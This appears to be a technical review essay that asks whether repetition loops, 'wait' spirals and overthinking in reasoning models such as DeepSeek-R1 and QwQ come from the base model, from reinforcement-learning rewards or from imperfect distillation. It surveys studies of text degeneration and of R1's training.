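# Repetition loops and overthinking in reasoning models: inherited from the base model or made by training?

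## The failures and the three explanations

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Well-known examples include DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team. The written reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, helps these models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. But some traces repeat one sentence until the model reaches its output limit, some keep breaking off and starting again, and some go on at length about an easy question. Language models fell into repetition well before they were trained to reason, so these failures may be an old defect that has returned. They may also result from the newer training.

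*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) prints a trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model that learned to reason by imitating QwQ-32B. The model is solving a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. The letters A to L are split at random into six pairs, each pair forms a two-letter word in alphabetical order, and the solver must find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model first finds the right formula for the number of pairings. It then writes that the two letters in a word are in alphabetical order, follows this with "Wait, no, hold on", tries the pair (D, C), and reaches the same fact again. It restates the goal of the problem several times and moves on to the pairs that contain G, where it returns to the fact about alphabetical order. It then repeats "Therefore, the word is the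 same as the pair sorted" and never reaches an answer.

The overlong answer looks quite different. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ, what 2 plus 3 is. Its response was 901 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and contained thirteen solutions, the first of which was complete at token 39. In the later ones, the model counted objects, checked by subtraction, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and considered modular arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 used 936 tokens on the same question, working through it with apples, fingers, a number line, and two oranges with three bananas. Both models answered 5 without getting stuck.

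These two cases mark the ends of a range. At one end is the verbatim loop, in which the same string repeats many times. A program can detect this kind of loop. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of thirty consecutive units of text appears in it at least twenty times. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separates numerical loops, made of digits, from statement loops, made of whole sentences, and counts a numerical loop once the repeating digits fill more than 500 tokens. This rule can count a correct answer as a loop. Duan and colleagues meant to prevent this by capping the required precision at 500 digits, but one of their sample problems asks for 700 decimals of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that writes one digit per token would be counted as looping.

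A "wait" spiral is a run of self-interruptions ("wait", "but", "alternatively") that brings no progress. The wording may change each time, so somebody has to judge whether the text adds anything new, because counting repeated strings will not find the spiral. In an example from Duan and colleagues, Qwen3-32B works on a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers and reaches two consistent solutions. It writes that such puzzles normally have one, so it must have made a mistake, then looks for another approach and reaches the same two solutions. Eventually the whole passage repeats word for word. The OpenThinker trace similarly repeated the same idea in different words (semantic repetition) before it entered an exact loop.

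Overthinking, at the other end of the range, is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. It doesn't have to repeat anything. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the thirteen solutions by method, it found seven different methods. They measure the waste by the share of the response up to the first correct answer, which here is 39 of 901 tokens, or 4.3%.

### How a reasoning model comes about

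A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In pretraining, the model is trained on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and each update raises the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model, and the tendencies it has acquired make up its pretrained prior. Because the model's output becomes part of its next input, a phrase it has just repeated is also evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. If a sentence already appears forty times on a page, it is reasonable to predict that it will appear again.

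Looping depends heavily on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling at temperature T instead gives a token with probability *p* a new probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/T. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged, below 1 the likelier tokens gain, and temperature 0 means greedy decoding. Suppose the model gives 60% to restating a fact and 40% to moving on. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 69 to 31, and at 0.1 about 98 to 2. If the model faced this choice twenty times with the same odds, it would restate the fact every time in about one trial in 27,000 at temperature 1, but in about seven trials out of ten at 0.1. At low temperature, a slight preference is therefore enough for a loop, wherever the preference came from.

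Base models continue text and do not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains them further on requests paired with good responses, often followed by training on people's preferences between responses. This produces an instruct model, the ordinary chat assistant. When Chen and colleagues tested instruct models on mathematics problems, the models gave one solution per problem and stopped.

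Distillation here means training a student model on reasoning traces that a teacher model wrote, with the same next-token prediction objective as in pretraining. OpenThinker3 and the smaller models that DeepSeek released under the R1 name were trained this way. They had no reinforcement learning of their own, though people cite their loops as evidence about it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Training makes the whole of a successful attempt more probable, so it reinforces a needless check along with the step that solved the problem. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It then makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below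 it less probable. When all the answers score the same, the comparison provides no training signal.

Most developers combine these steps. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes imitation of traces followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages, and a preliminary round of imitation fixed this. A released reasoning model has therefore usually gone through pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning, and a loop in its output could come from any of them.

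### Why the cause matters

Some think a language model remains a predictor of human text however much it is trained afterward, and that later training only selects among things the base model could already write. Others expect enough reinforcement learning to replace what the model learned from human text with whatever behavior earns reward. Which view is right affects how much of what we know about base models also applies to the models trained from them.

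The survey by Hu and colleagues collects evidence on the related question of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only draws out existing ones. Yue and colleagues found that reasoning models do better than their base models when each gets one try at a problem, but that the base models catch up when each gets many. Ward and colleagues found internal directions for backtracking already present in base models. However, Liu and colleagues report that models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions that the base model did not. Hu and colleagues reconcile these findings by arguing that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only where earlier fine-tuning has supplied the component skills. This evidence is about abilities, though, and a model could get all its abilities from pretraining and still learn to loop or overthink in later training.

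Loops appear to be relapses into base-model behaviour. If a reasoning model that gets stuck behaves as a base model does, the prior seems to have survived training. If training made the loops, they are no evidence that the prior survives, and they would show that later training can create behaviour the base model lacked. Even in the first case, the inference needs care. People hardly ever write the same sentence two hundred times, so a looping model is not imitating a human author in any ordinary sense. At most, it is doing what a text predictor does once its output has drifted away from the text it learned from.

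Each explanation calls for a different fix. A defect from pretraining calls for different data or for decoding rules that discourage repetition, a defect from the reward calls for a different reward, and a poorly taught student model needs better training examples or more capacity.

### Three explanations

The first explanation is that reasoning models inherit their loops from the base model. Years before R1, researchers had described text degeneration, in which a language model starts producing repetitive or dull text. On this view, reasoning training mostly gives loops an opportunity to appear, because it makes models write very long texts on problems where they may run out of useful things to write. Duan and colleagues trace looping to text degeneration, but also argue that reasoning models have developed their own form of it, in which a model reasons from its earlier statements back to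 the same statements.

The second explanation is that the reward causes these failures. An outcome reward does not penalize length, so an extra check carries no penalty and occasionally corrects a wrong answer. A model trained this way could learn to keep checking even when nothing is left to check, and a bias in GRPO's original loss may add to the pressure. This explains overthinking quite naturally, but verbatim loops are harder to explain, because a trace that loops until it hits the length limit gives no final answer and so earns no reward. An outcome reward alone should train such loops away. It could still cause them indirectly, if the habit of self-interruption creates the spirals from which loops start.

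Pipis and colleagues argue for the third explanation, errors in learning. On their account, a student that learned its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. A teacher's trace mixes steps that make progress with steps that go back, restate or check. Steps that make progress are often hard to predict because they depend on understanding the problem, while restating a known fact is easy. A student that has not learned to identify the right step forward spreads its probability over many candidates, so the easy restatement becomes the most likely next step, even though the teacher was more likely to move on.

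They tested the idea on the trace about the letter pairs. They cut it just before the final loop and had both models continue from there five times each with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, while the teacher, QwQ-32B, never did, and one of the teacher's two distinct continuations reached the correct answer. They also sampled fifty continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained at least one of the insights needed for the solution. 34 of the teacher's did, and 1 of the student's. The repetition already in the text was evidently not enough to make QwQ-32B loop. But this is a single problem, cut at a point where the student was likely to do badly, and the teacher is about twenty times larger. The gap could reflect the student's size as much as distillation, and Pipis and colleagues count limited capacity among the sources of learning errors.

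The explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning might give a teacher the habit of writing "wait", a student might then copy the habit without learning when to stop, and a tendency from pretraining might turn the result into exact repetition. Each explanation may also account for different failures, with digit loops inherited, overthinking caused by the reward, and many of the students' statement loops caused by poor learning. Inheritance and learning error are not fully distinct, since a base model is also an imperfect learner of its training text. They differ in which text the model learned badly, the pretraining corpus or the reasoning traces.

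### What each explanation predicts

| | Inherited degeneration | Rewards that favour or tolerate length | Errors in learning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop rates | Base models loop about as often as reasoning models in texts of equal length | Spirals and overthinking grow during reinforcement learning and are rare in base models | Students loop more than their teachers, and small students most |
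| Form | Plain repetition of digits, phrases or sentences | Renewed checks and fresh starts, often after the right answer | Restated facts, or the same mistake again, at hard steps |
| Higher temperature | Loops fade and little excess length remains | Overthinking changes little | Loops fade, but traces stay too long if the errors are large |
| Changed reward | Loops survive a charge for length | Reasoning shortens and spirals become rarer | Little change unless training also improves the hard steps |
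| Internal signatures | The same repetition mechanism in base and reasoning models | A raised probability of "wait" where the answer already stands, absent in the base model | Less probability on the step forward than the teacher gives it |

Some of these rows distinguish between the explanations better than others. Loop rates are the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread, because a model that writes 20,000 tokens has many more chances to fall into a loop than one that writes 500. A higher rate after reasoning training therefore doesn't rule out inheritance unless the comparison adjusts for length. The wording of a loop can also mislead. Reasoning models often write "wait" and "alternatively", so one that inherited a tendency to repeat would repeat those words too.

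Raising the temperature does little to distinguish the three explanations if we look only at loops, because more randomness breaks up repetition under all three, as the arithmetic of the repeated fork suggests. The behavior that remains after the loops disappear is more informative. Pipis and colleagues found that the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer traces than QwQ-32B at high temperatures. This fits learning errors better than a pure decoding problem, though some of the extra length could also come from habits the students copied.

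Duan and colleagues observe that once a loop is under way, the model gives each next token a probability close to 1. That would probably happen however the loop began, so to learn about its origin, researchers have to measure internal signatures before the exact repetition starts, preferably in the base model and the teacher on the same text.

Changing the reward comes closest to an experiment on the cause, because the investigator can hold the base model fixed and vary only the reward. But a length penalty shortens every trace, which leaves less room for loops, whatever their cause. A fall in looping after adding such a penalty therefore supports the reward explanation only if loops also become rarer per token.

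## How base language models fall into repetition

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model, with an invented news article about unicorns. OpenAI had generated the article by picking each next token partly at random. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large an opening about unicorns in the Andes and instead used beam search to look for a highly probable continuation. Beam search resembles greedy decoding but keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. The continuation mentioned the National Autonomous University of Mexico and then repeated the name over and over.

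To measure how common this was, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method, starting from the first lines of web documents. A passage counted as looping if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that repeated at least three times. They also computed perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

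| Text | Passages that loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

The perplexities show that GPT-2 rated beam search's repetitive text as far more probable than human writing, so the repetition did not come from the search missing better text. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this gap reflects a property of language, since people avoid stating the obvious and so rarely keep choosing the most predictable word for long. They thought larger models trained on the same objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

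Text sampled from GPT-2 at temperature 1 looped no more often than human text. The model's full distribution therefore gave loops about the right probability, at least over 200 tokens, and the problem appeared when the software always picked the most likely token. But the sampled text was often incoherent, because at each step tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, and together they get picked fairly often.

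Their remedy was nucleus sampling. At each step, the software takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. The set may contain hundreds of tokens when many continuations are reasonable, but if one token has a probability of 97% and *p* is 0.95, it contains only that token. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why such cutoffs work in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

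### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that most phrases they tried, including random ones, became more probable with each repetition. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, gave the text to a model, and recorded the probability it assigned to every token in every copy, without having it generate anything. With "I love oranges", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" in the first copy with its probability in later copies.

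They computed three averages for the *n*th repetition:

- TP (average token probability) is the mean probability of the tokens in that copy.
- IP (rate of increased probability) is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the original sentence.
- WR (winner rate) is the share of tokens that have become more probable and also rank first among all possible next tokens. Greedy decoding would reproduce these tokens.

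Xu and colleagues tested a transformer with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After one repetition, more than 90% of tokens had become more probable in all three groups. The average probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and reached higher levels. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it produces sentences that already have a high probability under the model.

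Pasting the copies by hand allowed any sentence to be tested and avoided the stray tokens and small variations that occur in natural loops. But each token's probability was measured with the earlier part of the copy already in place, so the results are better evidence of how a repetition continues than of why the model starts one.

An invented example, in which the model chooses a whole sentence at a time, shows why the rise matters. After a sentence has appeared once, the model has a 30% chance of repeating it and a 10% chance of writing each of seven others. Each further copy raises the chance of another repeat, up to 97%, and the seven alternatives share the rest equally.

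| Copies so far | Chance of another copy, temperature 1 | Chance of another copy, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 56% |
| 2 | 55% | 91% |
| 3 | 75% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 94% | 99.94% |
| 6 or more | 97% | 99.99% |

Greedy decoding repeats the sentence at the first choice, because 30% is higher than 10%, and never leaves the loop, because each repeat makes the next more probable. At temperature 1, the chance of reaching six copies is 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.75 × 0.88 × 0.94, or about 10%, so sampling usually escapes early. After six copies, escaping takes about 33 more choices on average. At temperature 0.5, about half of all texts reach six copies, and escaping then takes more than 7,000 choices on average. Nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 would never escape after the sixth copy, because the repeat alone makes up the nucleus. It prevents loops mainly by making them easier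 to escape in the early rounds.

Xu and colleagues also used pasted repetitions to train models against the effect, a method they called DITTO. If *p* is a token's probability in one copy and *q* its probability in the previous copy, the loss is −log(1 − |*p* − λ*q*|). With λ = 0.5, the loss is smallest when each token is half as probable as in the previous copy. Half of the training used this loss and half used ordinary text. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, compared with 0.01% in human text, and the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 22.0%. The model also became slightly better at predicting real text, so training can reduce self-reinforcement without making the model worse. Xu and colleagues say they have not explained why models have it.

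### Objective, data or accumulated error

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective. Standard next-token training puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding always picks that token. It also never trains the model on its own continuations. They found excess repetition even when the model predicted only the next word of human text. Its top choice had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

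Their alternative, unlikelihood training, keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty of −log(1 − *p*) for each unwanted token, where *p* is the token's probability. In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are all those that appeared earlier in the text, except the correct next one. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and training penalizes tokens in repeated sequences. With greedy decoding, the share of four-word sequences that were duplicates fell from 44.2% to 28.3% after token-level training and to 5.8% after both kinds of training, compared with 0.6% in human text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty reduced its share from 50.6% to 4.2%.

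These effects are large, but a penalty on repetition would probably reduce repetition whatever its cause. Models trained with unlikelihood entered fewer loops, but Xu and colleagues found that they still gave rising probabilities to pasted sentences, so the tendency that keeps a loop going remained.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, look for the cause of repetition in the training data instead. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by their share of duplicate word pairs, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and the output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the data.

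Repetitive texts may differ from others in many ways, so Li and colleagues also ran a more direct experiment on whole datasets. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. During training, the researchers hid repeated phrases from attention at a rate of 60%, so the model often had to predict a word without seeing its earlier occurrences. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. On Wikipedia text, the share of duplicate word pairs in greedy output was 47.1% with normal training, 38.3% with random hiding and 9.8% with repeated phrases hidden, compared with 3.6% in human text. Results were similar on legal documents and web pages.

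This is the best evidence for the data explanation, but the experiment changes more than the data. It hides exactly the words a model would copy from, so it may also prevent the model from learning to copy, an ability other researchers attribute to attention circuits called induction heads. Perplexity on real text rose from 22.0 to 28.3, but only to 23.5 when words were hidden at random, so the model had lost something useful for predicting text.

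Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows fairly clearly what it lost. They examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text. Roughly half were grammatical, about a quarter belonged to the topic of the text, and the rest were stock expressions. When they hid the earlier occurrences from a normally trained model, only the topic words became noticeably less probable. An article about generals keeps using the word "general", so a model that copies topic words predicts real text better. Loops may occur when a model takes this copying too far.

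A third explanation is exposure bias. During training, a model predicts each token from text in the training data, but when it generates, it predicts from its own output. One bad token can lead to an unfamiliar context, where further errors are more likely. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) apply a bound from imitation learning to this problem. If the average error per token on human text is ε, the total error over *T* generated tokens lies between *T*ε, when errors do not accumulate, and *T*²ε in the worst case. They measured error against a stand-in for the true distribution, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. For a small GPT-2 generating up to 512 tokens, the total error grew almost quadratically.

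By their measure, error accumulation increased the error of greedy decoding by 61% and that of sampling at temperature 1 by 39%. With greedy decoding, 90% of four-token sequences were duplicates, compared with 19% for sampling. But beam search had more excess error than greedy decoding (70%) and slightly less repetition (81%), so more accumulated error does not always mean more repetition.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) are more sceptical in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, where they found that a model could still write good text after a prefix of repetitive sentences it had generated itself. As Xu and colleagues point out, the study sampled these continuations at random. A random choice can break the pattern, so that the next sentence no longer begins like the repeated one. With greedy decoding, the same model might well have stayed in the loop. Recovery under sampling is therefore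 compatible with self-reinforcement, though it suggests that text that has gone wrong need not keep getting worse.

### How far one explanation covers the others

Li and colleagues argue that repetition in the training data underlies the rival explanations, because the fixes based on them all end up penalizing repetition. Their strongest evidence is against the "high-inflow" explanation that Fu, Lam and colleagues gave in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020). A high-inflow word is one that tends to follow many different words, so a text easily returns to it. Fu and colleagues reduced repetition by merging each such word with the word before it into a single vocabulary item. Li and colleagues found that merging only the pairs that repeat within a text worked almost as well, although these pairs made up 8.1% of the training words, compared with 31.1%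 for the high-inflow pairs. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse.

Their argument against blaming the training objective is weaker. They tested ScaleGrad, a relative of unlikelihood training that also penalizes words already present in the text. Penalizing all of them reduced duplicate word pairs from 47.1% to 12.5%. Penalizing only the repeated ones gave 17.5%, but penalizing an equal number chosen at random gave 23.0%. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on singling out repetitions.

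They also regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. They point out that topic words become more probable on their second appearance, and that sample texts from the model trained with hidden repetitions did not fall into endless loops. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the pasted-sentence measurements on that model. DITTO also did much worse in their tests, reducing duplicate four-word sequences by only about 13%, from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas Xu and colleagues had halved them. The two groups used different models and generation settings, so it is unclear how much of the problem DITTO solves.

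I think the data and the objective are parts of one cause. Li and colleagues kept the likelihood objective but changed what the model could learn from repeated words, which greatly reduced repetition. Welleck and colleagues also greatly reduced it by changing the objective and keeping the data. So neither factor is enough to produce loops regardless of the other. Exposure bias is part of the cause too, because the model learns from ordinary text that earlier words tend to return, then applies this to contexts it almost never saw in training, such as a sentence repeated ten times in a row.

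Other properties of the network also seem to matter. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared how often 17 pretrained models get stuck repeating a single token. Each run starts from random tokens and repeatedly appends the model's most probable next token, with the model seeing only the last two tokens. Out of 96 starts per model, Pythia-160M got stuck in 43% and GPT-Neo-125M in 5%, although both are transformers of similar size trained on the same dataset. Removing near-duplicate documents from a Pythia model's training data hardly changed its result.

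So models of about the same size trained on the same data can behave quite differently. However, a two-token window is far from normal use, and nine tokens of preceding text are enough to change the results substantially. Vera Zúñiga did not measure loops in generated text and says the comparison cannot refute Li and colleagues' training experiments.

### Features to compare with later loops

Temperature dependence is the easiest feature to check. In base models, loops are very common under greedy decoding and rare at temperature 1. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition increased sharply below temperature 0.9. When they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, 0.78% of passages looped, and lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised this to 8.86%. Their passages were only 200 tokens long, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of long reasoning traces.

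The rise in a model's probability of repeating a sentence is informative mainly over the first few repetitions. The pasted-sentence test can measure the speed of this early rise in both a base model and the reasoning model made from it, without waiting for either to loop.

The test should also cover long texts. Xu and colleagues trained a version of DITTO on repetitive sequences of only 150 tokens. This version suppressed self-reinforcement at first, but the probability of repetition rose again as the pasted text got longer. So a model that has learned to avoid loops in short answers may still fall into them in long ones.

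Loops in base models also become less common with scale, up to a point. Li and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models from Meta, with greedy decoding. Repetition fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Holtzman and colleagues were right that size alone would not solve the problem, though it helped more than their argument suggests. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found that small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, still loop when transcribing scanned documents. They reduced the rate of looping by up to 87.6% by training the models to prefer good transcriptions over looping ones.

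Instruction tuning can also reduce repetition, depending on the data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, the rate of duplicate word pairs in its output fell from 47.8% to 15.1%. They then made an instruction dataset from Wikipedia text, which contained about twice as much repetition as Alpaca. Fine-tuning on this dataset raised the rate to 54.1%, and a mixture of the two gave 41.6%. The question-and-answer format alone evidently did not prevent repetition. If the same holds for reasoning traces, which often restate facts and recheck results, training an instruct model on them could bring back some of the repetition that instruction tuning had removed.

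## Loops and "wait" spirals reported in released models

Developers have warned about loops in reasoning models since 2024. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* model card lists "Recursive Reasoning Loops" as a limitation, meaning that the model may reason in circles and write a long response without a conclusive answer. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, carries the same warning in its November 2024 listing, *Qwen* (2024). An older wording, preserved in hzhwcmhf's edit *Update README.md*, specifically mentioned complex logical problems. That would fit the learning-error explanation, which predicts loops at hard steps, but neither version gives the frequency of loops.

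DeepSeek advises users of R1 to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably at 0.6, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Its *generation_config.json* defaults to a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the reasons. Greedy decoding made models with long outputs repeat themselves more, and it made results vary a lot between checkpoints. In the last round of reinforcement learning, temperatures above 0.7 led to incoherent text. GPT-2 also repeated itself under greedy decoding and became incoherent under free sampling.

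The advice may have started with the distilled models, which were trained only by imitation. It refers to "these models" and comes directly after the command for running the 32-billion-parameter one in an older version of the card, preserved in the edit history of a copy by danielhanchen. DeepSeek later extended the advice to the whole R1 series.

Loops under greedy decoding are also weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than they seem. R1-Zero generated its training attempts at temperature 1, and R1 generated those in its last round at 0.7. Reinforcement learning can only discourage loops that occur in these attempts, so a loop that appears only at temperature 0 would never have lowered the model's reward. A model could have learned not to loop under its training settings and still loop under greedy decoding.

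### R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best case for separating the effects of reinforcement learning and imitation, because DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on any reasoning traces. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

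Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero's faults as poor readability and language mixing, but it probably also repeated itself at times, because they used a repetition detector when making the first training examples for R1. They sampled traces from R1-Zero at temperature 1 and kept those with correct answers and a readable format, with the detector as one of the filters. GPT-2 rarely looped at this temperature, but its passages were only 200 tokens long, while R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues give no loop rate for R1-Zero, or for the base model at the same length, so reinforcement learning may have created the loops or may only have made the outputs longer, giving loops more chances to occur.

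Three experts listed words that indicate reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and the count of these words in R1-Zero's responses rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. R1-Zero had no teacher's traces to copy, so the habit of interrupting itself must have grown through reinforcement learning.

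Some of this growth may not reflect a change in style, because responses also became much longer, which would increase the count of most words. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and responses immediately became longer, at about the time "wait" spiked. The count also includes both checks that find a mistake and checks that achieve nothing, so it cannot show when self-interruption turned into spirals. The base model had also already seen reasoning text, since its training data included a lot of mathematics and, according to Guo and colleagues, some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

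Language mixing shows how a tendency from pretraining can grow when the reward ignores it. Guo and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. They also found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model became steadily less consistent in its language during reinforcement learning. Adding a reward for staying in the target language kept consistency stable but slightly reduced coding performance. Repetition could have developed in the same way, but they report no equivalent experiment for it.

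R1 itself is much harder to interpret. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same way. DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate these examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate traces, keeping about 600,000 after filtering. It then trained the original base model on those traces and other data, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues caution that R1's vivid style of reasoning mainly reflects choices they made. Some of those choices should have reduced overthinking. For example, they generated short example answers to sums such as 5 + 4. R1 still went on at length about 2 + 3, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it overthinks simple questions. The return to the base model may have weakened the effect of the early examples.

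### Rumination

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) read R1's long traces by hand and divided them into four stages. R1 first restates the problem. In the "bloom cycle", it breaks the problem down and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders its earlier work in "reconstruction cycles", which often begin with "wait" or "alternatively". Finally, it expresses confidence and settles on an answer. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces using these stages, and the researchers inspected the labels. A quarter of the traces came from mathematics problems, and the rest from grammatically confusing sentences, harmful requests and questions with supplied passages.

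R1 spent about the same amount of text on the first and last stages in every task. Most of the difference in length between tasks came from reconstruction. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to get shorter. Occasionally a later cycle was long because R1 tried a new approach. In the short cycles, it mostly returned to something it had already examined or dropped a new idea before finishing it. Marjanović and colleagues call the repeated returns rumination, after the way cows rechew their food.

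In one example, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. It treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. In the second cycle, it fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240. In the thirteenth, it is still comparing the two answers and gets 240 again, and in the twentieth it gets 480. The 240 counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three, and the twentieth cycle still assumes that he sits there. Further checking was reasonable because the answers disagreed, but the checks repeated the mistake that caused the disagreement, as the learning-error explanation predicts. Another trace fits the reward explanation better. In it, R1 correctly works out that a robe needs three bolts of fibre, then keeps re-examining the phrase "half that much", although nothing in the problem suggests another reading.

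The researchers measured rumination by the share of five-word sequences that repeat within a trace and by the diversity of its words. Repetition was higher and diversity lower on harder mathematics problems. However, R1 writes more on harder problems, and a long text about one subject tends to reuse more phrases. The diversity measure divides the entropy of the word frequencies by the logarithm of the number of words, but this does not fully correct for length, because entropy tends to level off in a long text while the logarithm keeps growing. Still, length cannot explain all the differences in repetition, because the tasks with the most reconstruction did not always have the most repetition.

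Accuracy also varied with trace length. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 solve each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME 50 times at temperature 1 and sorted the traces for each problem into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell, and the average across all problems followed the same pattern. R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly and almost always failed with more than twelve. With seven to eleven digits, accuracy again rose and then fell as traces got longer.

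Comparing traces for the same problem rules out differences in problem difficulty as the reason long traces are wrong. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two other explanations. R1 may make an early mistake and produce a long trace while trying to recover, or it may reach the right answer and then reject it. The extra reasoning causes the error only in the second case.

In a few traces, R1 broke down completely on very long contexts. On a task that involved large collections of code, it sometimes got stuck and repeated itself, apparently without end. When the researchers hid a fact in a text of 120,000 tokens and asked about it, R1 once began to answer and then switched to a Chinese tutorial on a programming technique.

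### Adding "Wait" by hand

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini, without doing any reinforcement learning themselves. When the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to end its reasoning, they could make it continue by blocking the end marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then correctly finds three after "Wait" is added.

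Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. Blocking the end of the model's reasoning twice let it solve one more problem when "Wait" was added, and no more when "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing was added. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, blocking the end without adding a word reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%.

The gains from adding "Wait" levelled off by the sixth one. Muennighoff and colleagues report that stopping the model from ending its reasoning too many times can send it into repetitive loops, but they do not say how often this happened. They tested with greedy decoding, which is the setting most likely to produce loops, and suggest that a higher temperature or a repetition penalty might help. They also note that a limit of about 30,000 tokens improved scores slightly by forcing a final guess when a model was in an infinite loop,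 so some models fine-tuned on their data evidently got stuck without any added "Wait".
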